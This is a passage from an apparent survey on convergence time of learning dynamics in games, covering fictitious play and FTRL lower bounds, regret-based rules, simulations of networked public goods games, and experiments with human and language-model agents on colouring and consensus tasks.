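The agents never match and never earn anything, and their actions never settle. But each plays 0 about half the time, so the frequencies of their actions approach a mixed equilibrium, in which both toss fair coins and neither could do better by changing its behaviour. If the agents instead played 0 whenever there was a tie, they would match from round 3 on.

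When theorists say that fictitious play converges, they usually mean that the frequencies of agents' past actions converge. Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that these frequencies approach an equilibrium in every game with a potential, wherever play starts and however agents break ties. The proof gives no estimate of how long this takes.

### The staircase

Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023) constructed games in which fictitious play takes extremely long to settle, in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*. Both agents always earn the same payoff, which is therefore a potential. In their worked example, agent 1 chooses a row and agent 2 a column of this table.

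| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive payoffs run from 1 to 7. When the agents earn 1, only agent 1 can gain by switching, which raises the payoff to 2. Then only agent 2 can gain, and they continue to alternate until they earn 7, in the only stable profile. Agents who respond to each other's last action reach that profile in six moves. Under fictitious play, they go through the same sequence of profiles but reach the stable one only in round 990.

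| Payoff | Rounds | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2–3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4–10 | 7 |
| 4 | 11–37 | 27 |
| 5 | 38–173 | 136 |
| 6 | 174–989 | 816 |
| 7 | 990 onwards | |

When the payoff rises to 6 in round 174, agent 2 could earn 7 by moving from column 2 to column 3. But over the previous rounds, column 2 would have earned it 815 and column 3 nothing, because agent 1 had never played row 2. Column 3 gains only 1 per round on column 2, so its total equals column 2's after 815 rounds and exceeds it after 816.

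The same calculation works for every stair. Let T_k be the length of the stay at payoff k. The agent whose turn it is to move has a current action that would have earned k − 1 in every round of the previous two stays, while its next action would have earned nothing. The next action catches up by 1 per round, so

T_k = (k − 1)(T_{k−1} + T_{k−2}),

plus one round if the agent stays put in a tie. The stays therefore grow roughly like the factorials 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and 720. The next table applies this formula to larger staircases, with a range that covers every way of breaking ties.

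| Actions per agent | Moves when agents respond to the last action | Rounds of fictitious play before the top |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 552 to 1,025 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.6 to 4.7 million |
| 10 | 18 | 4 × 10^15 to 8 × 10^15 |

The frequencies take even longer to settle than the actions. In the four-action game, agent 2 plays column 3 in every round from 990 on, but that column does not make up 90% of its past plays until round 9,890.

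Unlike the exponential runs in minority games, this delay needs neither exact payoffs nor a wide range of them. With ten actions, the payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 19. If each payoff changed by up to 0.1, each step up would still raise the payoff by at least 0.8, and action pairs off the staircase would have payoffs of at most 0.1. The agents would still climb one stair at a time, and the lengths of their stays would still multiply.

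### Follow-the-regularized-leader

Follow-the-regularized-leader, or FTRL, is a smoothed version of fictitious play. Let U(a) be the total payoff that action a would have earned so far. The agent chooses the probabilities x(a) that maximise

Σ x(a)U(a) − R(x)/η.

The regularizer R is a penalty that is usually lowest when all actions are equally likely, and the learning rate η sets the weight of past payoffs relative to this penalty. If R is the negative of the entropy, the agent plays each action with probability proportional to e^(ηU(a)). This is the logit formula with the total past payoff in place of the current one. In the matching game, if the other agent has played 0 in 60 rounds and 1 in 40, an agent with η = 0.1 plays 0 with probability 88%. As η grows without limit, FTRL turns into fictitious play.

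Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* that smoothing does not remove the delay. They had to modify the staircase first, because FTRL agents who start with equal probabilities on all actions find the top of the original within a few rounds. In the new game, each agent has an extra action that heavily penalises the other agent unless the other is at the foot of the staircase. Since the agents play every action with equal probability in the first round, all actions except those at the foot start with a large deficit.

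The proof shows that FTRL agents cannot skip a stair, even though they always put some probability on other actions. If the learning rate falls as t^(−α) with α below 1, an agent needs only about t^α rounds to shift its probability from one action to the next, while the other agent needs a number of rounds proportional to t before it reacts. Each shift is therefore complete before the next one begins.

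Anagnostides and colleagues also show that the expected potential never falls if the learning rate is constant and small enough, even when all agents update at once. But agents that barely change their behaviour may still be far from an equilibrium. For example, after 1,000 rounds in which one action was better, an agent hardly reacts when the other action becomes better.

The doubly exponential bound in the paper's title applies to fictitious play among many agents. In the game behind this bound, each of the n agents has two actions, and all earn the same payoff. The staircase is now a path through the 2^n profiles that changes one agent's action at a time. Profiles that are not consecutive on the path must differ in at least two agents' actions, so no agent can skip ahead by changing only its own action. With three agents, one such path is 000, 001, 011, 111, 110. A profile's payoff is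 its position on the path, or 0 if it is not on the path. Whether the bound also holds for FTRL with a small learning rate is an open question.

Coding theorists call such a path a snake in the box, and some of these paths contain a fixed fraction of all 2^n profiles. The time spent at each successive profile again grows at least factorially, so the total time is at least the factorial of a number exponential in n.

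The three bounds differ in what has to be close to an equilibrium.

| Rule and game | What must be close to an equilibrium | Start, ties and timing | Rounds needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, two agents with m actions | Frequencies of past actions | Foot of the staircase or a random pair; any tie-breaking; simultaneous | Order of 4^m · ((m/2 − 2)!)^4, divided by m² for the average over random starts |
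| FTRL, two agents with m actions | Current probabilities, with nobody able to gain more than 1/(8m) | Equal probabilities; no ties arise; simultaneous or in turn | 2^Ω(m log m) |
| Fictitious play, n agents with two actions | Current actions | Start of the path; any tie-breaking; simultaneous | (C · 2^n)! for a constant C > 0 |

The FTRL bound holds for every regularizer that treats all actions alike.

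The first two rows concern two agents joined by one edge, the smallest possible network, so the delay comes from the agents' memory and the arrangement of the payoffs, not from the network. In the third row, each payoff depends on everyone's actions and is not a sum over edges. None of these bounds therefore covers two-action games on sparse networks, such as the coordination and minority games of earlier sections.

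### Slow averages in zero-sum games

In a two-agent zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss. Many of these games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no stable profile in single actions, so only the frequencies of the actions can settle. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these frequencies always settle under fictitious play. The usual measure of progress is the duality gap, the total amount the two agents could gain by best-responding to each other's frequencies. In 1959, Samuel Karlin conjectured that this gap is at most of order 1/√t after t rounds.

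Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample in 2014, but it needs an adversary who breaks ties to slow play down. In 2025, Wang constructed a game with ten actions per agent in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3), and no ties occur after a prescribed first action. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) extends this to every whole number k ≥ 2, using a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per agent in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. For k = 5, each agent has 31 actions, and reducing the gap to a tenth of its size takes 100,000 times as many rounds.

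The gap in each of these games still shrinks polynomially, but no single exponent works for all of them. Convergence is slow because the agents play in separate rounds. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites a 1998 result by Harris that the gap shrinks as 1/t if agents adjust continuously.

### Low regret without a stable profile

Learning rules can achieve low regret much faster than they reach a stable profile. An agent's regret is the total payoff it would have earned by always playing the single action that is best in hindsight, minus what it actually earned. Fictitious play does not always keep regret low. The two agents who never match earn nothing, although either action would have matched half the time, so each has an average regret of ½ per round.

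FTRL with the entropy penalty does better. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that its average regret after T rounds is at most 2√(ln m / T) whatever the other agents do, where m is the number of actions, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the learning rate is suitable. With ten actions, this bound is about 0.03 after 10,000 rounds.

Average regret falls even faster if all agents use the rule in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* by Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), under which they expect each action's next payoff to resemble its last. With n agents and up to d actions each, no agent's total regret exceeds 96√n(2 + ln d), however long they play. For 100 agents with two actions, this guarantees an average regret below 0.01 after about 260,000 rounds. The average of all play is then close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the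 current profile need not be stable.

The four-action staircase shows why. By the end of round 600, each agent has earned 3,376. Agent 1's best single action would have earned 3,378 and agent 2's 3,377, so their total regrets are only 2 and 1. Yet agent 2 could earn 7 instead of 6 in every round by switching to column 3, which it does not do until round 990. Regret compares totals over all past rounds, in which column 3 would have earned only 2,989, while a profile's stability depends on what each action earns now.

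Agents with low regret may keep switching forever, as the conformist and the nonconformist do under regret matching. But in potential games, low regret does lead to a nearly stable profile if agents take turns and move only when they gain at least ε. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that this takes at most exp(O(1/ε²)) rounds. The potential limits the agents to O(1/ε) moves, and the total time elapsed grows by at most a factor of O(1/ε) from one move to the next. Each wait can be a multiple of all the time before it, which is also why the staircase games are slow.

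*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* by Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) studies a simple form of regret matching. An agent plays each action with probability proportional to its regret for not having always played it, and ignores actions with negative regret. On staircase games, average play comes within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium in O(1/ε²) rounds, but the current strategies need exp(Ω(1/ε)) rounds to come within ε of a Nash equilibrium.

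A variant called regret matching⁺ resets negative regrets to zero after every round, so an action that did badly long ago has no deficit to make up. In potential games where agents update in turn, the agents' current strategies under this variant reach an ε-equilibrium within O(1/ε⁴) rounds. This is strong evidence that the accumulated deficits cause the delay.

Current strategies can also converge quickly on a network. Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, studies games in which each agent's payoff is a sum over its edges and all agents' payoffs add up to zero. The games have H stages, and actions at one stage can affect the situation at the next. With N agents and A actions each, the final strategies are within ε of an equilibrium after about N²H³(log A)/ε iterations, ignoring constants and smaller factors, so halving ε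 roughly doubles the number of iterations.

The result requires every agent to know all the payoffs and how the game moves from one stage to the next. The agents must also announce their full strategies after every update, so the process is closer to a joint calculation than to learning by watching neighbours. For games that continue indefinitely, even computing an equilibrium in strategies that stay the same over time is PPAD-hard.

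## Measuring convergence time by simulation

For many games on networks, no theorem gives a useful estimate of the convergence time, so researchers have to measure it by simulating play. Misiak and Dziubiński did this in February 2026 for public goods games in which agents choose how much effort to make. Their results also show that a simulation can mislead, because some runs appeared to have settled long before they had.

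### A public goods game with adjustable effort

Suppose the residents of a block of flats each decide how much to heat their own flat. Heat leaks through the walls, so residents need less heating of their own when their neighbours heat more. In the model, agent i's best response is

x_i = max(0, 1 − δ × total effort of i's neighbours),

where δ, between 0 and 1, measures how well a neighbour's effort replaces one's own. An agent with no active neighbours makes an effort of 1, and an agent whose neighbours together provide at least 1/δ makes none. One randomly chosen agent updates at a time, and n updates count as a round.

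*Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria* (Bervoets and Faure, 2018) gives a potential that rises whenever an agent in such a game switches to its best response. The potential doesn't limit the number of moves, because effort is continuous and the gains can become ever smaller. By contrast, best response stops within O(n²) moves in a yes-or-no game from *Complexity of equilibria in binary public goods games on undirected graphs* (2023), where every move changes the potential by at least ½.

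Misiak and Dziubiński stop a run once every agent's effort is within 0.0001 of its best response. With a much smaller tolerance, the last small adjustments would take so long that they would obscure how long it takes to determine which agents contribute at all. A much larger tolerance would end runs too early.

### The speed of the final approach

Near a stable equilibrium, the distance to it shrinks roughly like

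exp(−(1 + δλ)t/n),

where t is the number of updates and λ is the lowest eigenvalue of the graph formed by the active agents, those whose effort is above zero. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a graph if we can write numbers on the nodes, not all zero, so that the numbers on each node's neighbours add up to λ times its own. On a cycle of four agents, the numbers 1, −1, 1, −1 give λ = −2, which is the lowest eigenvalue of that graph.

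Agents correct errors in this pattern most slowly. In equilibrium, each agent on the cycle makes an effort of 1/(1 + 2δ). Suppose agents 1 and 3 do h more than that and agents 2 and 4 do h less. When agent 1 updates, its neighbours together provide 2h too little, so its best response is still 2δh above its equilibrium effort. At δ = 0.45, one update reduces its error only from h to 0.9h. Each agent updates once a round on average, which gives the following times.

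| δ | Share of the error left after an update | Rounds to shrink the error by a factor of e (about 2.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.45 | 90% | 10 |
| 0.49 | 98% | 50 |
| 0.499 | 99.8% | 500 |

At δ = 0.5, the agents no longer correct such errors, so every profile in which agents 1 and 3 make some effort a and agents 2 and 4 make 1 − a is an equilibrium. Above 0.5, the errors grow until two opposite agents make all the effort. Just above 0.5, the errors grow as slowly as they shrink just below it.

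The proof bounds the average squared distance. Leventhal and Lewis had proved the same kind of bound in *Randomized Methods for Linear Constraints* (2008) for solving linear equations by correcting one randomly chosen variable at a time. A bound on the squared distance guarantees only half the rate for the distance itself, but the full rate is accurate for the cycle when δ is close to 0.5.

The stopping rule checks how far efforts are from best responses, and this gap can be much smaller than their distance from equilibrium. On the cycle, an agent's gap to its best response is 1 − 2δ times its distance from equilibrium. At δ = 0.49, a run with a tolerance of 0.0001 can therefore end while efforts are still about 0.005 from equilibrium, fifty times the tolerance.

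### Two networks with the same eigenvalues

The eigenvalues of the whole network do not by themselves determine the convergence time. Misiak and Dziubiński tested this by comparing two networks of five agents, both with the eigenvalues 2, 0, 0, 0 and −2. One is a star, with a central agent linked to four others (the leaves). The other is a four-agent cycle plus a fifth agent without neighbours. Convergence slowed sharply near δ = 0.5 on the cycle, but only slightly, and at a different value of δ, on the star.

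They differ because the star's centre stops making any effort once δ exceeds ¼, since the four leaves at full effort then provide more than it needs. The leaves have no other neighbours, so they no longer influence each other, and each goes to an effort of 1 at its next update. After the centre has stopped for good, it takes about two rounds on average for all four leaves to update. Below ¼ all five agents are active, but 1 − 2δ is at least ½, so the error shrinks by a factor of e at least every two rounds. The star would be slow only if all five agents were still active near δ = 0.5.

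To predict slow convergence, we therefore need to know which agents will be active. Misiak and Dziubiński worked this out for paths. The active agents form blocks separated by single idle agents, and each block length has a threshold value of δ at which it loses stability. In simulations with 100 agents, convergence times peaked near the thresholds for blocks of eight, six, four and two agents, which are 0.532, 0.555, 0.618 and 1. They also peaked around 0.5, which the thresholds approach as blocks get longer. With 101 agents and δ exactly 0.5, runs took 3,500 to 5,000 rounds.

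In random networks, the active agents can form almost any pattern. The researchers could often explain a slow run only afterwards, by looking for the part of the network that had delayed it.

### Idle agents who wake up late

A run can also be slow because the agents first settle on the wrong set of contributors. For example, if five agents on a path with δ = 0.99 all start at zero effort, and agents 2 and 4 update first, the efforts become 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Agent 3 stays idle because its neighbours already do more than enough.

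Agents 1 and 2 now adjust to each other, and so do agents 4 and 5. Both pairs slowly approach an equal split, with an effort of about 0.5025 per agent. Agent 3 has no reason to contribute while agents 2 and 4 together provide more than 1/δ, or 1.0101. But their total is falling towards 1.0050, and after about 530 rounds it drops below this threshold and agent 3 starts to contribute. This moves both pairs away from the equal split, and the efforts soon reach 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the only stable equilibrium.

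Misiak and Dziubiński call this a reshuffle. Each time the two agents in a pair take turns, the error shrinks by a factor of δ, so we can calculate when agent 3 wakes and how settled the others look then.

| δ | Rounds until agent 3 wakes | Largest gap to a best response at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 30 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | about 530 | 0.00005 |
| 0.999 | about 7,600 | 0.0000005 |

At δ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.0001 would usually end the run about 60 rounds before agent 3 becomes active, and the simulation would report a profile that isn't an equilibrium. Misiak and Dziubiński lowered the tolerance to 0.00001 to show the reshuffle. Each time δ moves ten times closer to 1, the tolerance has to be about a hundred times smaller.

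On this path, a reshuffle occurs when agents 2 and 4 are the first two to update, which happens in 8% of runs. Other update orders can also cause one. Out of 10,000 simulated runs, 20.89% converged slowly.

One reshuffle can also set off another. Misiak and Dziubiński joined many copies of the five-agent path into a chain by linking agent 4 of each copy to agent 1 of the next. They chose a starting state in which agent 1 of every later copy is idle because agent 4 of the previous copy contributes. When a reshuffle makes that agent 4 stop, the next agent 1 starts contributing, and its copy begins the same slow adjustment. The numbers of reshuffles and rounds therefore grow in proportion to the size of the network. At δ = 0.99, each further copy adds roughly 460 rounds, so a chain of 100 agents takes more than 9,000.

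This growth is far from exponential, and random play is very unlikely to produce the required starting state. But shorter chains do occur without design. In a random network of 100 agents with ten neighbours each, the researchers saw three reshuffles in a row, each triggered by the one before.

### How many runs, and what to report

The five-agent path shows why an average can mislead. If a fifth of the runs take 530 rounds and the rest take about five, the mean is 110 rounds, although no run takes close to 110. Adding the standard deviation doesn't help much, as *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (2013) points out for randomised programs whose running time varies. A mean and standard deviation of 100 rounds each could come from a process in which 14% of runs last more than 200 rounds, or from one in which half the runs end immediately and the other half take exactly 200. It is better to plot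 the share of runs still going after each number of rounds.

Many of the charts in the public goods study use ten runs per setting. That is enough to show where convergence is generally slow, but too few to detect rare outcomes reliably. Even on the five-agent path, there is a 10% chance that none of the ten runs is slow. A 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs once in 100 runs requires about 300 runs.

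The results should also include runs that hit the time limit. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in the All-or-Nothing Public Goods game on Networks*, Meylahn (2025) simulated 50 agents who learn how far to trust their neighbours. In each game, a randomly chosen agent and all its neighbours decide whether to pay for something they get only if all of them pay. Meylahn proved that eventually either everyone always pays or nobody ever does. For the simulations, Meylahn placed the agents at random points in a square, linked those within a certain radius of each other, and stopped each run after ten million games.

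| Radius within which agents are linked | Unfinished runs, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 52% |
| 0.20 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 5% |
| 0.30 | 0.6% |

At a radius of 0.20, an average over the finished runs would describe only the fastest 37%. The median is above ten million games, and the true mean is at least 6.3 million. A plot of the share of runs still going is accurate up to the time limit. Here that share fell so slowly that Meylahn suspects a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extremely long runs can dominate the mean. When the agents were instead evenly spaced on a circle, each with the same number of neighbours, every run finished.

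### Varying the start and the schedule

Simulations should also vary the starting point, which can affect both how long agents take to settle and where they settle. At δ = 1, two linked agents are in equilibrium whenever their efforts add up to 1, so they have a continuous range of equilibria. Bervoets and Faure found such ranges in more than 99% of the 11.7 million networks of ten agents that they checked.

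The order of updates also affects convergence time. On the five-agent path with δ = 0.99, changing the order can lengthen a run from a few rounds to hundreds.

If all agents update together, they can switch back and forth forever, as in the minority game. This happens, for example, when 100 agents are all linked to each other, δ is 0.5, and everyone starts at zero. This network's lowest eigenvalue is −1, so if the agents update one at a time, the error near the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of e every two rounds. Bervoets and Faure proved that one-at-a-time updates have the same stable sets of equilibria as continuous adjustment, whereas large simultaneous jumps may not.

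### Telling a pause from the end

A simple way to check the tolerance is to repeat the runs with one ten times smaller. If some runs now end with a different set of active agents, the original tolerance was too loose. If none do, it may still have been too loose, because the active set could change even later.

For the public goods game, a more reliable check follows from Misiak and Dziubiński's conditions for a stable equilibrium, and it requires no waiting.

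1. Take the agents who are active when the run stops and solve the linear equations for their exact equilibrium efforts.
2. Check that all these efforts are positive.
3. Check that the neighbours of every idle agent provide more than 1/δ in total.
4. Check that 1 + δλ is positive, where λ is the lowest eigenvalue of the graph of active agents.

On the five-agent path with agent 3 idle, the third check fails immediately because agent 3 would get 1.0050 but needs 1.0101. The fourth check catches runs that have stalled near an unstable equilibrium. For example, in a random network of 100 agents with 80 neighbours each at δ = 0.125, all agents approached the same effort level and then moved away from it so slowly that the stopping rule could end the run there.

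Many games have no such check, so a long period without change is only weak evidence that play has settled. In one run on a random network with five neighbours per agent, most agents were close to their final efforts by round 100, but the set of contributors last changed around round 300. In Meylahn's simulations, the total level of trust hovered around one value for a long time before suddenly moving to its final state, as in the metastable populations. A run that reaches its time limit during such a period is accurately reported as "not converged after ten million games", even if nothing changed in the last nine million.

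## Testing the predictions on people and language models

Simulated agents follow a programmed rule, but the rules that people and language models follow have to be learned from experiments. Researchers place participants on a network, show each one only its neighbours' choices, and observe the group. Most of these experiments end when the group reaches a shared goal, such as full agreement. Reaching the goal can take much longer than reaching a stable profile, because many stable profiles fall short of the goal and best responders would stay in them.

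### Thirty-eight people colouring a network

In *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, Kearns, Suri and Montfort describe two sessions held in January 2006 with 55 students. In each game, 38 students controlled one node each and could change its colour at any time. They had five minutes to find a proper colouring, in which no two neighbours share a colour, using the fewest colours that allow one. Students earned $5 for each game the whole group solved in one session, and for each game they individually ended without a conflict in the other. The payment rule made no noticeable difference.

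The students solved 31 of 38 games, half of them within 44 seconds. Four of the six networks were cycles, three of them with extra links. The other two grew by preferential attachment, where new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links.

| Network | Colours | Average distance between two people, in links | Games solved | Mean duration | Colour changes under a simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
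| Simple cycle | 2 | 9.8 | 5 of 6 | 144 s | 378 |
| Cycle with 5 extra links | 2 | 5.6 | 7 of 7 | 121 s | 687 |
| Cycle with 20 extra links | 2 | 3.3 | 6 of 6 | 66 s | 8,265 |
| Cycle with two "leaders" | 2 | 2.3 | 7 of 7 | 41 s | 8,797 |
| Preferential attachment, sparser | 3 | 2.6 | 2 of 6 | 220 s | 1,744 |
| Preferential attachment, denser | 4 | 2.1 | 4 of 6 | 155 s | 4,703 |

The mean durations count an unsolved game as 300 seconds, so they are lower bounds for the three networks with unsolved games. Leaving those games out would be worse, because the hardest network, the sparser preferential-attachment one, would look easier than the simple cycle. Its two solved games took 59 seconds on average, while the cycle's five solved games took 113 seconds.

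All four cycle-based networks need only two colours, so relabelling turns the colouring task into a coordination game. The students finished sooner when extra links shortened the distances between them.

Strict best responders, who switch colour only when this reduces their own conflicts, would usually have failed on the simple cycle. Under this rule the cycle has about 87 million stable profiles, and only two of them are proper colourings. In all the others, an agent in conflict has one neighbour of each colour, so switching only moves the conflict to its other side. The students had to make such switches to solve the cycle. They also created conflicts on purpose. Kearns and colleagues counted 181 cases in which a student without a conflict switched colour and created one, and many students said that they wanted to break a deadlock.

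The last column of the table comes from simulating a rule that picks a random agent with a conflict and gives it a free colour if there is one, or a random colour otherwise. The rule puts the four cycle-based networks in exactly the opposite order of difficulty from people, probably because it ignores how many conflicts an agent has. A leader with 19 neighbours and one conflict, if picked, has a 50% chance of switching to a colour that gives it 18 conflicts. People seem to be more careful, and eleven of the exit surveys mention choosing the colour with the fewest conflicts.

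In some games, the students could see the whole network, which made them faster on the cycle-based networks, where they quickly recognised which of the two solutions was closer. On the preferential-attachment networks, they solved six of eight games with a local view but none of the four with the full view. The game and the network were the same, so the extra delay came from the participants. Kearns and colleagues suggest that the full view overwhelmed them or distracted them from their own neighbours.

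### Long links help agreement and hinder colouring

Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, gave 36 students colouring and consensus tasks on the same 18 networks. The basic network was a chain of six groups of six. Everyone in a group was linked to each other, and a single link joined each group to the next. The researchers replaced links within the groups by random ones with probability q, for six values of q from 0 to 1. The students had three minutes per game and earned $2 each if all 36 succeeded together. They solved all 18 colouring games and 17 of the 18 consensus games, in which everyone had to agree on one of nine colours.

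As q rose, consensus became faster and colouring slower. The number of solutions at q = 0 helps to explain the difference. Colouring needs six colours there, and each group can arrange them almost independently of the others, so there are about 5.6 × 10^16 proper colourings. Consensus has only nine solutions, and the whole chain has to settle on the same one.

At q = 0, each group quickly agreed on a colour and then kept it even when other groups had chosen differently. Every student had five neighbours in the same group and at most two outside it, so nobody could reduce their conflicts by switching alone. There are 531,441 ways to assign one of nine colours to each of the six groups, and best responders would stay in any of them. The students still reached agreement in two of the three games at q = 0. In the third, almost everyone had chosen blue when orange spread from a single group through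 much of the network, and time ran out before they agreed.

Judd and colleagues also simulated agents who update at random times and always pick the colour with the fewest conflicts. These agents reproduced both trends, including the point where colouring becomes harder than consensus. This suggests that the effect of long links comes from the tasks and not from anything peculiar to people. But the researchers found no simple rule that matched the actual times well. Students' influence on others also varied more than their positions in the network could explain.

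### A network that should take exponentially long

In *Human Matching Behavior in Social Networks* (Coviello, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2012), groups of 16 or 24 people had five minutes to pair up with their neighbours so that nobody was left over. Everyone earned the same if the group succeeded. The participants largely followed a rule the researchers call prudence, leaving a partner only if an unpaired neighbour proposed to them.

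Under this rule, the number of pairs never falls, much as a potential never falls under best response, but it can stay the same for a long time. When someone leaves a partner for an unpaired neighbour, the old partner becomes unpaired, so the number of pairs doesn't change. It rises only when two unpaired people become neighbours and pair up. Coviello and colleagues designed a network and proved that forming the last pair on it takes exponentially many rounds from almost every starting point with one pair missing.

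People on the 24-person version of this network failed to form a full set of pairs in any of their three games, although groups on every network quickly came close. The failures fit the prediction but are weak evidence for it. If the chance of success was the same in every minute, fifteen minutes without success rule out an average wait of less than about five minutes, at 95% confidence. The result is therefore consistent with an average wait of ten minutes as well as one of ten million years.

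### Language models on tasks that should be easy

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) placed a copy of a language model at each node of networks with 4, 8 or 16 agents. The agents exchanged messages with their neighbours for a fixed number of rounds and then each gave one final answer, so the benchmark measures whether a group succeeds, not how long it takes. Its tasks include colouring, agreeing on 0 or 1, pairing up and electing a leader.

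Most models could reach consensus, but they were much worse at colouring. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, the best overall, succeeded in 99% of consensus tasks and 62% of colouring tasks. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 99% and 5%. The researchers tested networks of up to 100 agents with Gemini 2.0 Flash only, and its success rate fell to almost zero on every task. These models are all well over a year old, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models perform.

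The colouring task allows one more colour than the largest number of neighbours any agent has, so best responders who take turns finish in one round. The groups failed because some agents settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, and others assumed a strategy without telling their neighbours.

*Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. Agents on the same platform got consistently better results when they were given parts of a standard algorithm as pseudocode than when they had to work out their own method. The benefit varied by model, and Qwen agents barely responded to the guidance.

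In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) placed 3, 5 or 11 agents on a cycle and had them all choose between two colours at the same time. On an odd cycle, at least one pair of neighbours must share a colour, so the best possible result is a single conflict. As in any minority game, best responders who all start on the same colour keep switching forever. Agents running GPT-4.1 or o3-mini stayed in such loops. Agents running o3 usually escaped, because some of them noted privately that they should wait a turn before switching.

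Agents that did no reasoning and simply updated with probability 0.3 stayed closer to the best result than the o3 agents did on all three cycles. That probability is near the ¼ that gives the lowest bound on waiting time in Penna and Viennot's analysis when everyone has two neighbours. The loops therefore come from the timing, and participants can escape them by varying when they update. Weaker models may only need to be told how, since o3-mini agents given o3's notes escaped in two of three trials on the three-agent cycle. All of these tests were small, with five runs of 15 steps per setting in the main experiment.

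### Thirty-six agents who must agree

*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) tested seven language models in a consensus game that other researchers had used with people. Each game had 36 agents running the same model. They had 50 rounds to agree on red or blue, all choosing at the same time. In most settings, half of the agents would earn £0.20 for agreement on red and £0.15 for agreement on blue, and the other half the reverse. No agent earned anything unless all 36 agreed.

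The newest model, ChatGPT 5.6-sol, reached agreement in 129 of 180 games. The table shows how many of the 30 games in each setting ended in agreement.

| Network | No messages | Messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential attachment | 28 | 30 |
| Small-world (local links plus random ones) | 23 | 30 |
| Nine groups of four, with few links between groups | 0 | 18 |

The six open models, all older, succeeded in only 165 of 2,160 games. In comparable experiments, people's success rate ranged from 18% to 95%, depending on the setting. Much of the difference in the models' results clearly comes from the models themselves. When agents on a preferential-attachment network could send messages to everyone, Qwen 2.5 3B succeeded in all 30 games and Mistral Large in 28, but three other models never succeeded. Qwen 2.5 32B agents gave up their preferred colour only when nearly all their neighbours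 had chosen the other one.

ChatGPT 5.6-sol agents came closest to the majority rule, and so to best response. This helped them agree on most networks, but it also explains why they never agreed on the nine groups of four without messages. Every agent there has more links inside its group than outside, so once each group has agreed internally, no agent following the majority rule switches. This can happen in 512 ways, and all nine groups agree with each other in only two of them. The failure is therefore due to the network, and agents who followed the majority less closely might have done better on it. Messages helped because agents could share what they knew about more distant groups and propose that their whole group switch.

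The students in Judd and colleagues' experiment reached agreement without messages in two of three games on a similar network. However, they had no conflicting preferences and could move at any time, so this does not show that people are better at the task.

Most of the successful games ended within 30 rounds, while many of the others stayed on a plateau. Jones and colleagues conclude that more rounds would have made little difference, except in a few settings, such as ChatGPT 5.6-sol with messages on the nine groups. But plateaus can end suddenly, as they did in Meylahn's simulations, so we know only that the unfinished games needed more than 50 rounds.

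### Longer memory can speed up settling or slow it down

In the naming game, two neighbours meet, each says a word, and both gain if the words match. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 games of 1,600 meetings each, with 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents using ten letters as the words. Every agent had three neighbours and remembered its last 2, 5 or 10 meetings. Four of the eight networks were "decentralised", with short paths and few clusters, and four were "centralised", with longer paths and tighter clusters.

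A group counted as settled once the number of letters in use stayed close to its final value. Each meeting involves two of the 16 agents, so eight meetings make one round.

| Networks | Agents remember 2 meetings | Agents remember 10 meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 419 meetings (52 rounds) | 615 meetings (77 rounds) |
| Centralised | 926 meetings (116 rounds) | 190 meetings (24 rounds) |

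Longer memory slowed settling on decentralised networks but made it almost five times as fast on centralised ones. However, the fast groups settled with different clusters using different letters, so settling time means little here unless we also know how many conventions survive. Longer memory left more letters in use on both kinds of network. Agents who linked clusters had the lowest success rates because they kept meeting neighbours who used different letters.

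The agents' choices fitted fictitious play better than a rule that repeats whichever choice has earned the highest payoff. They roughly best-responded to their partners' recent record rather than to the latest move. This does not cause the exponential delays of fictitious play, which arise only because agents never forget. An agent that remembers only its last ten meetings forgets its partners' old behaviour after ten more.

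### Two papers that seem to disagree about networks

In October 2026, Passaro, Flint and colleagues reported in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that the network strongly affects how agents reach agreement. Dhayalkar's *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, from the same month, measures something different, although its title appears to contradict their finding.

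Passaro and colleagues measured how long populations take to agree on one of two words in the naming game. Asking a language model for every choice would have been too expensive, so they used tables that earlier research had extracted from four models. The tables give the probability of each word for every possible memory of the last five meetings. Using them, the researchers could simulate between 1,000 and 100,000 agents.

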